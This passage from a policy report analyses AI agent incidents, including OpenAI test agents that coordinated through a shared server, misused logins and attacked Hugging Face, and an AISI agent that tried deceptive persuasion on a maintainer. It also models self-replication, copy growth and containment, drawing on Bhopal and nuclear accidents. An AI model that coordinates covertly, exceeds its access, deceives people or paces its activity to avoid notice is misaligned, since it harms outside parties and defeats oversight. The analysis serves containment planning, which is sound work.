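A limit on the number of agents would have had a disadvantage too, because it would have reduced the number of attempts at each task. OpenAI has not published the exact number of agents, but 20,000 spread evenly over the 898 tasks would mean about 22 attempts at each. A tenth as many would mean about two, which is too few to measure how often a model succeeds at a difficult task.

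### If OpenAI had stopped the tests on 27 June

A stop on 27 June would have ended the agents' control of the shared server after about a day instead of nine. It is less clear that it would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI's stop in early July did not. The earliest runs in METR's data began at about 21:00 on 7 July, after the repairs, and an agent was on the internet roughly three hours later. A stop in June followed by the same two-day repair might only have moved the attack to the beginning of July.

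The outcome probably depended more on what responders looked for while the tests were stopped. OpenAI reports that on 27 June responders had already linked the alert to agents using the server as an improvised message board. The repairs on 5 and 6 July dealt with the server's known weaknesses and erased the messages, but agents could still leave new ones. If OpenAI had kept the tests stopped until it could explain why agents with separate tasks were writing to each other, it might have found and dealt with the impossible tasks and the shared storage.

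Such a pause might have lasted weeks, and on 27 June it would have looked excessive, because no harm to anyone outside OpenAI was known. But OpenAI later lost the use of the tests and of a family of models, so even a month's delay would probably have been the smaller loss.

### If the agents had had no shared channel

Separating the agents would not have kept them all off the internet. The first agent reached it about 16 hours before any agent posted a message on the rebuilt server. Agents also did not need a group to misuse a login. On 13 May, an agent in a training run searched Hugging Face for a missing file, using a login that someone had exposed online.

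But the attack's size depended heavily on sharing. When one agent found logins or a way to read data, it posted them, and hundreds of others could use them. Without a shared channel, a single agent would have had to make all three discoveries. If 1,200 agents make each discovery five times on average, the chance that at least one agent makes all three is about 1 in 11,500, compared with a 98% chance that the group makes all three and can share them. This calculation overstates the benefit of isolation because it treats the discoveries as unrelated. One agent made two of the three, so some agents were probably much better placed than others. Even so, a tenfold cut in the number of agents, which left a 6% chance, would do better only if isolation were far less effective than estimated here.

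Isolating agents that way takes more than closing one message board. Agents had started a different board several hours before the main one, and some exchanged files through outside services. OpenAI estimates that the main board carried at least 95% of the unauthorised messages sent through the shared server, but the agents might well have moved to another board if it had been unavailable. Operators would have to give each agent its own server, or one it can read but not write to, and also block its access to outside services. METR notes that agents from other companies have improvised message boards too.

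### Incidents with fewer copies

Less than two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face ended, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had an incident involving far fewer agents. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute deliberately tests models under permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters switched off. From 25 to 28 July, AISI ran 122 attempts at two hacking challenges, according to Willison (2026). Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that the tests involved seven models, and that agents took 19 actions outside the intended scope in 10 of the attempts.

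Seventeen of these actions came from Mythos 5 and the rest from GPT-5.6 Sol. Some were aimed at real people. In the case that worried AISI most, an agent used "sustained, potentially deceptive behavior" to try to get a software maintainer to accept its code. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

AISI noticed unusual network traffic on 28 July and contained the incident within about an hour, according to CIR Magazine's *AI agents cross test boundaries in govt assessment*. That was much faster than OpenAI's response, but agents may have been active for up to three days before AISI began to respond. The maintainer's refusal protected the software project independently of AISI's response.

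A tighter limit on runs would not have reliably prevented this incident. If each run independently had the observed 8% chance of an unsanctioned action, 12 runs instead of 122 would still have had a 64% chance of producing at least one. But the expected number of runs with an unsanctioned action would have fallen from ten to one, and fewer outsiders would have had to protect themselves.

| Incident | Agents involved | Time before anyone noticed | Who noticed | What happened next |
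|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's first message board, from 12 May | Unknown | About two weeks | An internal team | Agents kept using the server until OpenAI rebuilt it in early July |
| Attack on Hugging Face, 11–13 July | About 700 | Up to two days | Hugging Face's monitoring | Most agents stopped for an unknown reason, and Hugging Face shut out the rest |
| AISI's tests, 25–28 July | 10 of 122 runs | Up to three days | AISI's network monitoring | AISI contained it within about an hour |
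| Anthropic's tests, January and April | Unknown | Over six months and about three months | Anthropic, while reviewing old records | Anthropic had stopped all its hacking tests when the review began |
| Deleted jobs on an Anthropic cluster | 1 | Until people missed their jobs | People using the cluster | The jobs were already gone |

The incidents went unnoticed for anywhere from days to months, with no obvious relation to the number of agents involved. Those at Anthropic took longest to discover, perhaps because nothing broke and no victim complained in time. The attack on Hugging Face, by far the largest, was among the quickest to be noticed. This is consistent with large incidents being easier to notice, but the cases are few, and the organisations had very different monitoring.

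In the cluster incident, one agent did all the damage before anyone could react. Restricting which jobs it could delete would have helped, but a moderate limit on copies or a faster stop would not. The AISI incident is similar in one respect, since a single agent with internet access was enough to reach the maintainer. In both incidents, what each copy could access mattered more than the number of copies.

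### Why the incidents don't give a rate

To estimate how often agents cause incidents, we also need to know how many comparable runs went well. Of these organisations, only AISI has published a clear figure for a single set of tests, which is 10 runs out of 122. The sample is small, so even if the runs were independent, the true rate could be anywhere from roughly 4% to 15%. It would also apply only to this mixture of models under these conditions. AISI acknowledges that its design choices partly enabled the behaviour, and Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* quotes its advice to interpret the incident "with caution and nuance".

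We know that 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, but not how many were launched. If 20,000 were launched, 3.5% joined the attack, and if 90,000 were, under 1% did. Neither percentage is the chance that a single agent starts an attack, because most of the 700 joined one that other agents had started. In that sense the attack was one incident, and the rate of such incidents depends on how many similar test campaigns ended without one.

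We also cannot separate the effect of the number of agents from the effect of how hard each one worked. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to use the message board if they had harder tasks and more computing power for reasoning. The July tests combined a very large number of agents, many impossible tasks and some very large computing budgets. The same number of agents might have caused no trouble if every task had been solvable, and a few hundred persistent agents might still have caused an incident. Publishing the number of trouble-free runs for each combination of task and budget would help to settle this, and OpenAI presumably has most of the data.

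The known cases are also a biased sample, because they include only incidents that someone noticed. Anthropic searched its old records, but a company that has not done so may have had similar incidents without knowing. The record could be missing many small incidents, or a few serious ones that nobody connected to an AI system.

Almost all these agents were taking hacking tests, usually with some safeguards switched off, so ordinary use may be much safer. After the incident, OpenAI measured how readily a model breaks into infrastructure during these tests, and found that this tendency can drop more than 100-fold when the model runs with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. With a 100-fold drop, 30,000 agents with the normal setup would cause as many such break-ins as 300 without it, which is a larger reduction than cutting the number of agents tenfold would bring. However, the result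 is preliminary and concerns a behaviour that OpenAI already knew to look for.

OpenAI calls the attack "an outlier scenario" that required a rare combination of events. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a Planned Obsolescence post that one of the investigators wrote in a personal capacity, calls it "a major warning shot". The combination of impossible tasks and a shared server was unlucky, but OpenAI had seen agents respond to similar conditions in May. With tens of thousands of runs, even a rare combination is likely to come up again.

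## Stopping copies that are beyond their operator's reach

OpenAI was able to end the attack on Hugging Face because the models behind it ran on OpenAI's chips, even though the agents were working inside another company's servers. If copies run on somebody else's chips, the developer can't pause them or lock their weights. Copies can end up there if the developer publishes the weights, someone steals them, or a system copies itself.

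### How copies get out of reach

A developer that publishes a model's weights deliberately gives up control. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, points out that users of such a model can easily remove its trained refusals and switch off any monitor that comes with it. The developer can repair a flaw only by publishing a corrected version and hoping that people adopt it. If a million copies are running and users update 95% of them, 50,000 still have the flaw. Each user can stop their own copies, so most accidents with open weights should be easy to contain one at a time, but nobody can stop all the copies at once.

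Someone who steals a model's weights can run copies beyond the developer's reach, often without the developer knowing. Changing the encryption keys no longer helps once the thief has a readable file, and recovering the file doesn't help much, because nobody can prove that it was the only one. The developer's own limit on copies doesn't bind the thief, who can run as many as they have chips for. A criminal group with one rented server might manage a few hundred copies, while a state with large data centres could run millions. The best time to contain a theft is therefore during the transfer, while a cap on outgoing data can still slow it down.

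A system could also copy itself without permission, using either its own weights or those of an open-weight model. AISI says the possible harm ranges from the nuisance of a persistent spam program to costly cyberattacks. There may be nobody in charge of such copies to arrest or deter, and each copy can make more.

### Whether AI systems can copy themselves

AISI measures this ability with RepliBench, a set of simplified tasks covering four stages: obtaining weights, obtaining computing power, installing a copy on it, and keeping access to it. In early 2023 the best model succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the benchmark's 20 evaluations. By summer 2025 two models succeeded over 60% of the time.

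AISI nevertheless considered models unlikely to succeed in real conditions. A system would have to complete several steps in a row without anyone noticing, and the models were better at obtaining money and computing power than at installing copies and keeping them running. If a system had an independent 60% chance of completing each of the four stages, it would complete all four only 13% of the time. But if twenty copies each tried independently, there would be a 94% chance that at least one succeeded. The true chances must be lower, because the real tasks are harder and people may be watching.

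Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, rate the evidence that models can replicate on their own as "Speculative". They found two relevant studies, one weakly for and one weakly against. The rating describes the quality of the evidence, not how likely replication is. They also warn that researchers may never be able to test the most dangerous abilities realistically, because a responsible researcher can't let a model try to spread across the real internet. Strong evidence may therefore be missing even after models can replicate on their own.

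Both assessments cover models from mid-2025 or earlier. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) also concludes that agents can't yet replicate fully on their own with publicly available techniques, but it relies on AISI's work from 2025. The attack on Hugging Face suggests that models have improved since then. OpenAI's agents took control of computing clusters and later regained access they had lost. They weren't trying to copy themselves, but what they did resembles the later stages of RepliBench, where the 2025 models did badly.

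AISI reported that there was "not yet evidence" of models trying to replicate spontaneously, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. But a person could still instruct a model that is able to replicate to do so, so a lack of inclination would offer only partial protection.

### How fast the number of copies could grow

If the number of copies doubles every d days, then after t days it is

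starting copies × 2^(t/d).

Suppose it doubles daily, which is an illustrative rate, not a forecast.

| Starting copies | Day 7 | Day 10 | Day 10, with computing power for only 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12,800 | 102,400 | 5,000 |
| 10 | 1,280 | 10,240 | 5,000 |
| 1 | 128 | 1,024 | 1,024 |

If copies double daily, starting with 10 instead of 100 cuts the number on day 10 tenfold. Stopping the larger group on day 7 rather than day 10 cuts it eightfold, so responding three days faster helps almost as much as a tenfold smaller start. The smaller start gives responders about 3.3 extra doubling times, because 2^3.3 is about 10. That is 3.3 days if the copies double daily, 23 days if they double weekly, and a little over three hours if they double hourly.

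With a 5,000-copy ceiling, however, a group that starts with 100 copies reaches the ceiling after 5.6 days and one that starts with 10 reaches it after 9 days, and from then on the two groups are the same size. By day 10, the larger start has produced about 28,900 copy-days of activity and the smaller one about 12,400. By day 30, the totals are 128,900 and 112,400, a difference of 13%. Limiting the starting number therefore delays growth, but the limit on the computing power that the copies can obtain determines the worst case.

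A developer's limit on its own copies may not reduce the number from which the spread starts. If a single copy escapes, the spread starts from one copy whatever the limit was, and the limit helps only because fewer copies had the chance to escape. The limit does reduce the starting number if a shared flaw makes every copy escape at once. In that case, limiting the developer to a tenth as many copies means a tenth as many escape.

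Responders can also remove copies while the rest are spreading. Suppose the number of copies doubles each day and responders then delete a fixed share of them. If they delete 40%, 100 copies still grow to about 620 in ten days. If they delete 60%, the number falls to about 11. Responders can therefore shrink the population without finding every copy, as long as they delete more than half each day. Removing every copy is harder, and a single survivor could rebuild the population to 5,000 in about 12 days.

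Real growth would be less regular. The copies would probably take the chips that are easiest to get first and then spread more slowly. But *Signals in the Noise* describes a feedback loop in which an agent with more computing power becomes more capable, which helps it get still more computing power.

### Whether escaped copies could find chips, money and cover

There is a good case that escaped copies would remain few, because they would begin without chips, money or a legal identity and would have to compete with defenders who have all three. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a study for RAND, Vermeer (2025) expects that a rogue system might have to scrounge for computing power among scattered devices and fight their defences, while an AI tool built to hunt it could use whole data centres.

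A few thousand copies can run on fewer chips than one might expect. Based on the earlier estimate of how many copies a given amount of computing power can run, one H100 chip runs about 40, so 5,000 copies need 125 chips. They might need 1,250 if each copy reads much more than it writes. The chips have to be close together. Two terabytes of weights would fill about 63 consumer graphics cards with 32 gigabytes of memory each, and a model split across that many homes would be very slow. For now, copies of the largest models probably need data-centre chips.

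This argument weakens as capable models get smaller. AISI estimated in 2025 that open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones, and developers keep reducing the hardware needed for a given level of ability. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) warns that each generation brings self-replication closer to being possible on cheap, accessible hardware, where containment would be much harder.

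The cost of renting chips would limit growth more than prevent it. At an assumed rent of $3 per chip-hour, 125 chips cost $9,000 a day and 1,250 cost $90,000. The theft of METR's credentials shows that a bill of about $29,000 a day can go unnoticed for three weeks. But 102,400 copies would cost between $184,000 and $1.8 million a day, which is much harder to hide or steal.

The need to avoid detection also slows growth. Cloud companies check who their customers are, and *Signals in the Noise* expects early attempts to gain power to leave obvious traces. It adds that more capable agents may learn to pace their activity and make it look legitimate, but a system that does this grows more slowly. OpenAI took almost 12 days to notice that its agents were on the internet in July. In that time, one copy would have become about 3,300 if it doubled daily, but only about three if it doubled weekly.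 Slow growth is dangerous only if it goes unnoticed for much longer. Anthropic's April incidents went undetected for three months, which is long enough for weekly doubling to turn one copy into more than 8,000.

The sceptical case therefore seems strong for the models of 2025 and for populations in the hundreds of thousands. It is weaker for a few thousand copies of a current model on rented or hijacked chips. No existing measurement settles how many such copies could survive.

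### Matching the response to the severity

Once copies have spread beyond one company, stopping them may mean shutting down infrastructure that other people need. Gruetzemacher sorts the possible measures into three classes by how much infrastructure they disrupt.

| Class | What authorities or operators do | Who else loses service |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Watch more closely, isolate particular systems, or close at most one data centre | That facility's users |
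| 1 | Shut down computing clusters or cloud regions, cut network connections, disable robots | Possibly whole countries |
| 2 | Shut down power and production on a wide scale | Possibly billions of people, including those who rely on medical equipment |

He proposes that authorities use a class of measures only when the incident threatens about as much damage as the measures would cause. Suppose closing a cloud region for a week costs $10 billion. If officials are certain the incident is real, closing it makes sense once the incident threatens more than $10 billion of harm. If they think there is only a 10% chance it is real, the threatened harm would have to exceed $100 billion. Officials who are uncertain therefore have a reason to wait, even though waiting does more damage as the number of copies grows.

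A capable system is easiest to stop just after it escapes, when it still depends on chips and networks that people can identify. Gruetzemacher calls this period the self-exfiltration window. In the growth example, 100 copies fit on three chips, which could all be in one building. Ten days later, there are 102,400 copies on about 2,600 chips, which could be in many countries. He expects few incidents to involve just two or three data centres, because copies that have left one building have probably reached many. Responders may therefore have to go straight from Class 0 to the severe end of Class 1.

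Class 1 measures also work only if the system depends on infrastructure that the authorities can reach, and Gruetzemacher warns that a sophisticated system may have moved to consumer devices. He describes a swarm of individually unsophisticated agents that are hard to eradicate because they are everywhere and keep copying themselves. Shutting down a few cloud regions would do little against it. Class 2 measures might work, but a government is unlikely to cut off its citizens' electricity to stop a swarm that does only moderate harm, so such a swarm could persist for a long time.

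Gruetzemacher suggests reducing the damage the measures themselves would do, for example by preparing food supplies that could survive a long network failure. Officials would then be more willing to act. These preparations would also help in other disasters, which makes them easier to justify than equipment useful only in an AI emergency.

### Options with worldwide reach

Vermeer examined what the United States could do alone and at short notice against a rogue AI that had spread around the world and threatened catastrophe. He considered an electromagnetic pulse, a shutdown of the internet, and specialised AI tools.

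**Electromagnetic pulse.** A nuclear warhead exploding high above the ground produces a pulse that creates sudden voltages in wires. At full strength it would put 500 volts into a wire one centimetre long, enough to destroy small electronic parts. But a windowless metal building weakens the field tenfold, and data centres may be among the better shielded buildings. Each explosion would produce strong fields over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering a tenth of the world's land would therefore take around 150 explosions, with pauses between them for the atmosphere to recover.

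The pulse could also wreck electricity grids, which people would need to fight whatever survived. Other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear attack and retaliate. Vermeer points out that nobody can know how well a pulse would work without setting one off, and he thinks it unlikely that all the conditions for success would hold.

**Internet shutdown.** This would aim to stop copies from spreading and coordinating. Governments could try it in several ways:

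- The companies that run the internet's main networks could stop announcing the routes by which data reaches them. The US government would need control of nearly all these companies at once, and most are probably outside the country.
- The 12 organisations that run the root of the domain name system, which turns website names into numerical addresses, could switch it off. Nine have their headquarters in the United States. Most lookups would fail after about a day, when stored records expired, but a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly.
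- Crews could disconnect the physical links. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and key groups of undersea cables would probably disrupt most traffic. There are more than 1,000 exchange points, however, along with satellites and private cables.

All of these would disrupt finance, public safety, and the control of power and water, but would not remove the copies already running. People would still have to find and delete those copies, and organise the work without the internet.

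**Specialised AI tools.** One proposed tool is "digital vermin", which Vermeer credits to his colleague Edward Geist. These programs would spread from machine to machine and use up computing power so that the rogue system can't use it. In the growth model, this lowers the ceiling on the number of copies. If the vermin occupied 80% of the capacity for 5,000 copies, only 1,000 could run. This in effect limits the number of copies after the incident has begun, but it also takes computing power from everyone else who uses those machines.

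Another tool, hunter/killer AI, would search for copies and delete them. It would need strong hacking skills and enough independence to beat an opponent that adapts, but people would also have to keep control of it. Vermeer doubts that a tool could meet both requirements. If people lost control of it, the tool could become a second incident. Gruetzemacher thinks such tools can't immediately remove the chips, power and networks that a system depends on, so they would be more useful for eradication, after other measures have cut the system off.

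Vermeer concludes that none of the worldwide options is likely to be reliable, though he rates the AI tools as relatively more promising. Authorities might still be able to contain escaped copies with local measures, such as cutting power to a data centre, which he deliberately left out of his analysis. He expects these to be better whenever authorities can identify specific targets. The worldwide options look attractive mainly when nobody knows where the copies are.

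### What officials wanted to know in an exercise

Decision-makers may not know at first that they are dealing with an AI. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a two-hour RAND exercise, Robot Insurgency, in which participants played senior members of the US National Security Council. In the first round, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second round, set a week later, investigators had traced the attack to uncontrolled AI agents spreading around the world.

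The participants' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. They regarded an attack by China as an act of war, which might call for military preparations around Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition, preferably including China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China and cooperate closely with it at the same time, so a wrong guess about the attacker could have ruled out the right response.

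Copies that doubled daily would have multiplied 128-fold in the week between the rounds, while officials investigated. Participants therefore looked for "no-regret" measures, which make sense whoever is responsible. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots and vehicles. Isolating data centres seems the most valuable of these against a spreading AI, because it can begin before anyone has established who is responsible.

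Participants didn't know how to carry out some of these measures. They wanted to shut down the riskiest systems without shutting down everything, but they had no list of vulnerable systems and doubted that the government could coordinate with all the companies involved. They also wanted a communication channel that an AI could not have compromised, and a prearranged contact with China. In two runs they discussed whether to encourage the public to destroy dangerous machines, but could not agree.

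The scenario was designed to be severe, so the participants' pessimism about stopping the agents is weak evidence of how likely success would be in a milder case. Only 17 of the 50 participants were current or former government officials, and most of the rest were researchers. Their requests for information are probably more reliable than their predictions, because they ran into the same information gaps in run after run.

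### Whether a chip registry would make containment possible

A registry of where AI chips are and who operates them would fill one of these gaps. Somani and colleagues recommend that governments track computing resources and share information about them. A registry would record chips without limiting their number, but governments would have to build it before the incident for it to be useful.

Suppose escaped copies can obtain enough computing power to run 5,000 of them, and 90% of it is on registered chips. If officials can reach every registered operator, and each operator can find and remove the copies on its chips, at most 500 copies will remain. Their number can't exceed 500 as long as operators keep them off the registered chips. If operators stop blocking them while those 500 are still running, the copies can return to 5,000 in just over three days. The registry therefore lets responders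 lower the maximum number of copies, but someone still has to clear the unregistered chips.

With the reporting threshold that Aguirre proposes, equivalent to about 1,000 H100 chips, the registry could miss the entire population, because 5,000 copies might need only 125 chips. Covering clusters of ten chips would limit each unregistered site to about 400 copies, but it would also mean recording many more sites and keeping their entries up to date.

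The registry would also have to identify someone who knows what the chips are being used for. Copies that rent computing power under a false name would be running in a large, properly registered data centre, among thousands of ordinary customers. Officials could cut the power to the whole building, but they would do far less damage if the cloud company could identify and close the suspicious account. Records of who rents the chips, and someone with the authority to act on them at night, may be as useful as the registry.

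For the largest data centres, a registry would mostly save time, because satellites can already find them. For small clusters, targeted containment could depend on a registry, since satellites are unlikely to help and the remaining options would be close to those that Vermeer found unreliable. Saving even a few days could matter early on. If one copy escapes and the number of copies doubles daily, finding the chips on day 3 instead of day 10 means dealing with 8 copies instead of 1,024.

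A registry would help less against a state that had stolen the weights and refused to open its data centres. If the weights were open, a registry could show where the model might be running, but investigators would still have to work out which copies were causing harm, since millions of legitimate users might be running the same model. A registry would also be much less useful once capable models could run on consumer hardware.

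## Lessons from chemical plants and nuclear reactors

Chemical engineers have argued since the 1970s about whether to keep a smaller stock of dangerous material on site or to guard a large one well. Chemical plant accidents help us compare quantity limits with containment because investigators have had decades to study them, while the serious AI incidents are only months old.

### Removing a hazard instead of guarding it

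In 1974 an explosion at a chemical plant in Flixborough, England, killed 28 people. The engineer Trevor Kletz explains in Chemical Processing's *Bhopal Leaves a Lasting Legacy* (2009) that the leak behind the explosion was large because the plant converted only 6% of its flammable raw material on each pass and recirculated the rest. Kletz, who worked for the chemical company ICI, asked whether plants needed such large amounts of material at all, and in 1977 he gave a lecture on the question called "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak".

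In *Inherently Safer Plants*, a later conference paper, Kletz recommends using so little of a hazardous material that "it hardly matters if it all leaks out". He calls a design inherently safer if it avoids a hazard, for example by using less of a material or choosing a safer one, instead of adding equipment to control it. An article in *Nuclear Engineering International* ranks the alternatives from best to worst. The AI examples in the table are approximate equivalents.

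| Kind of protection | In a plant | For AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Inherent | Keep almost none of the material | Don't give agents access they don't need |
| Passive | Fire insulation | A closed environment with no network connection |
| Active | A water spray that starts automatically | A monitor that pauses agents automatically |
| Procedural | A water spray that an operator turns on | A person on call who can end a test |

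Passive protection ranks below inherent safety because insulation can fall off, or workers can remove it and forget to put it back. By that standard, a software quota on AI copies is less inherently safe than it looks, because an employee can raise it and a fault can disable it. Owning few chips is a firmer limit because it holds regardless of what the software allows.

The best inherently safer designs sacrifice no output. Manufacturers once made nitroglycerine in stirred pots holding about a tonne, and operators sat on one-legged stools to keep themselves awake. Engineers then realised that the reaction was fast and only the mixing was slow, so they designed a reactor that holds about a kilogram and has about the same output as the pot. Limiting the number of AI copies, by contrast, usually reduces output.

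Kletz objected that designers accepted whatever amount of stock the process required without thinking about it. He did not want to ban large stocks. In a 1978 passage quoted in an introduction to the subject by the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE, 2012), he was sure that good design and operation could keep essential stocks under control.

### What failed at Bhopal

On the night of 2 December 1984, water entered a tank of methyl isocyanate (MIC) at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, run by a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide. MIC is a highly toxic liquid that gives off heat when it reacts with water. About 40 tonnes escaped over the surrounding neighbourhoods. IChemE's *Lessons Learned Database* gives an official death toll of 2,153 and unofficial estimates above 16,000. The range is so wide because little was known about how many people lived in the shanty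 town next to the plant.

The tank held 41 tonnes, according to Loss Prevention Bulletin's *Bhopal* (1985), which summarises Union Carbide's own investigation. *Bhopal* (Ayres and Rohatgi, 1987) reports that a second tank held about 21 tonnes. Together they held more than three weeks of output at the plant's peak rate of 1,000 tonnes a year, and demand had fallen sharply by 1984.

MIC was an intermediate that the plant made in one unit and turned into pesticide in another, so the plant could have used it as it was made. Storing it was convenient because one unit could run while the other was stopped. The unit that made MIC shut down on 23 October, but the stock remained. *Bhopal disaster*, an archived Wikipedia article, says the tank lost its gas pressure in late October, so staff could no longer pump the liquid out, but the company's timetable first records a failure to pressurise the tank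 on 30 November.

The plant had several protections, all of them impaired or unused that night:

| Protection | Purpose | Condition that night |
|---|---|---|
| Refrigeration | Keep the MIC near 0°C, where it reacts slowly | Off since June |
| Temperature alarm | Warn of a reaction | Disconnected |
| Spare tank | Take MIC from a tank in trouble | Nearly empty, but its gauge read about 20% full and nobody opened the valve |
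| Scrubber | Neutralise escaping gas with caustic soda | On standby, with pumps that staff had to start by hand |
| Flare tower | Burn escaping gas | Out of service, with a section of pipe missing |
| Water curtain | Wash gas out of the air | Reached 12 to 15 metres, while the gas left a vent about 30 metres up |

If six protections each had an independent 10% chance of being unavailable, all six would be unavailable one time in a million, but the failures at Bhopal had common causes. The plant was losing money, and managers had relaxed staffing and training standards and apparently switched off the refrigeration to save electricity. According to Loss Prevention Bulletin, people also did not recognise that a hazard remained after MIC production stopped. Protections for AI systems can fail together too. At Anthropic, one setting disabled both the filters and the record of what they would have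 flagged.

Without refrigeration, the staff also had less time to respond. Ayres and Rohatgi report that one of the heat-releasing reactions that turn MIC into a solid can run 200 times faster at 25°C than at 0°C. According to what appears to be a company document quoted in *The Crime of Union Carbide*, a campaigners' account, cooling would not prevent a violent reaction in a contaminated tank, but it would give staff longer to detect the problem and dispose of the contents. Limits on how fast data can leave a company's network similarly give staff more time to respond if someone is stealing weights.

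The warning signs were easy to dismiss. At 11 p.m. the pressure in the tank was 1.7 bar, up from 1.1 bar 40 minutes earlier but still within the normal range. A new shift had just started, and it isn't known whether the operator had seen the earlier reading. When a worker reported a leak at 11:45 p.m., the supervisor decided to deal with it after the next tea break. An alarm triggered by the rate of increase might have revealed the problem while the pressure was still in the normal range. Similarly, a monitor that counts misbehaving AI copies might catch a problem while the count is still low if it tracks how fast the count is rising.

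### What a smaller stock would have changed

Kletz argued that if the plant had used MIC as it was made, the worst leak would have been a few kilograms from a broken pipe. At 1,000 tonnes a year, the plant's output averaged about 114 kilograms an hour, so if a broken pipe had leaked all of it for two hours, about 230 kilograms would have escaped instead of 40 tonnes. Removing the stock would therefore have cut the release about 175-fold even with a slow response, but limiting it to a few kilograms would still have required someone to close a valve quickly.

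A partial reduction would have helped too, especially if the equipment had been working. The scrubber could neutralise about 8 tonnes of MIC an hour. The safety valve was probably open for about two hours, so if the release was steady, the scrubber could have neutralised about 16 tonnes.

| | 40 tonnes escape from the tank | 16 tonnes escape from the tank |
|---|---|---|
| No scrubber | 40 tonnes reach the air | 16 tonnes reach the air |
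| Scrubber at full capacity | 24 tonnes reach the air | None reaches the air |

Even a perfectly maintained scrubber would have been too small for the stock it protected. Containment of AI systems also has limited capacity. People at Anthropic see about 50 transcripts each week, which may be enough for an incident involving ten agents but not for one involving thousands. An operator can limit the number of copies so that its staff can handle the largest likely incident.

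A smaller stock would also have reduced the harm, however the water got in. Union Carbide considered both a deliberate act and a leak from nearby pipes that workers were washing without first blocking them off, and the cause is still disputed. Designers who rely on added protection have to foresee how an accident might start, but a smaller stock helps even if they don't.

### How quantity becomes a legal duty

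The European Union regulates chemical stocks through the Seveso directives, named after an Italian town contaminated by a chemical release in 1976. The directives impose more duties on a site when its stock reaches either of two thresholds, but they do not cap the amount it may hold.

| Substance | Lower threshold | Upper threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Chlorine | 10 tonnes | 25 tonnes |
| Anhydrous ammonia | 50 tonnes | 200 tonnes |

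At the lower threshold, the operator must notify the authorities and write a policy for preventing major accidents. At the upper threshold, it must also produce a detailed safety report and an internal emergency plan, and give the authorities the information they need to plan for the area outside the site. A site can also reach a threshold by holding smaller amounts of several substances. For example, 6 tonnes of chlorine is 60% of its lower threshold and 25 tonnes of ammonia is 50% of its own, so a site with both has a total of 110% and the lower-threshold duties apply.

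Thresholds also depend on how dangerous the material is. Ammonium nitrate has four entries in the list, with lower thresholds ranging from 5,000 tonnes down to 10. A similar law for AI might start to apply at 5,000 agents if they can only read public web pages, but at ten if they hold administrator passwords. It could require more monitoring and faster shutdown as the number of agents grew, without forbidding anyone to run them.

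It is hard to establish whether the Seveso rules have reduced accidents. Amec Foster Wheeler (2017) reviewed how countries had implemented the second directive and analysed accident databases, but was still considering ways to benchmark results for a future evaluation of the third. Serious accidents still happen at covered sites. Molé, writing for a safety software company, mentions the 2019 Lubrizol fire and the 2020 IQOXE explosion, though he believes the rules make accidents less likely. These two accidents don't show that he is wrong, because nobody knows how many accidents the rules have prevented.

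Rare events make even a large effect difficult to detect. Suppose a country averages two major accidents a year and a new rule halves the rate. The expected number of accidents over five years would fall from ten to five. But even if the rule had no effect, and 15 accidents occurred across the five years before it and the five years after, there would be about a 15% chance that five or fewer came after. Voluntary changes complicate the comparison further, since many companies reduced their stocks within a year of Bhopal. Regulators of AI would face both problems, and their count of incidents would also depend on how hard companies looked for them.

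American regulators mostly require companies to manage hazards well, not to remove them. The National Research Council's *The Use and Storage of Methyl Isocyanate (MIC) at Bayer CropScience* (2012) observes that this kind of management generally treats the hazard as already accepted. According to AIChE (2023), the US Environmental Protection Agency declined in 1996 to make companies analyse inherently safer alternatives, on the grounds that their safety teams regularly suggested such changes without regulation. An inspector can more easily check whether a scrubber works than whether a factory needs 40 tonnes of a hazardous chemical. Inspectors would have similar trouble judging whether an AI company needs 30,000 agents.

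### The case for strong barriers

Union Carbide's record is an argument for good containment. Its American operations, mainly at a plant in Institute, West Virginia, made about 20,000 tonnes of methyl isocyanate (MIC) in 1980, twenty times the Bhopal plant's peak annual output. The Institute plant always kept stored MIC at 5°C or below, and it had no disaster like Bhopal. But in 1985, soon after the plant restarted after a pause prompted by Bhopal, a leak of a different chemical there put about 100 people in hospital.

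Nuclear reactors are a stronger case, because they can't run without a large amount of fuel in one place. In March 1979, about half the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, inside a thick containment building. In April 1986, a reactor of similar size with no equivalent building exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine. By commonly cited estimates, Three Mile Island released about 15 curies of radioactive iodine and Chernobyl released nearly 50 million. The two reactors held broadly comparable stocks of radioactive material, so stock size can't explain the difference.

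The containment building doesn't account for all of the difference either. At Three Mile Island, most of the iodine stayed dissolved in water. Inert gases such as xenon dissolve less readily, and Chernobyl released only tens of times as much of them as Three Mile Island did. Some gas at Three Mile Island escaped through pipes to a neighbouring building, much as OpenAI's agents got out through a server that was supposed to supply software. At Chernobyl, a power surge destroyed the reactor, and a fire then carried material into the air for days. A building like the one at Three Mile Island probably wouldn't have survived the explosion intact.

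A reactor's containment building is in place before anything goes wrong, so it corresponds to isolating an AI system in advance, not to containing one after an incident. At Three Mile Island, operators did not notice for over two hours that a valve was stuck open, and they reduced the emergency cooling because they misunderstood what was happening. The accident is therefore good evidence for barriers that work without a correct diagnosis, but weak evidence for relying on people to detect and stop a problem.

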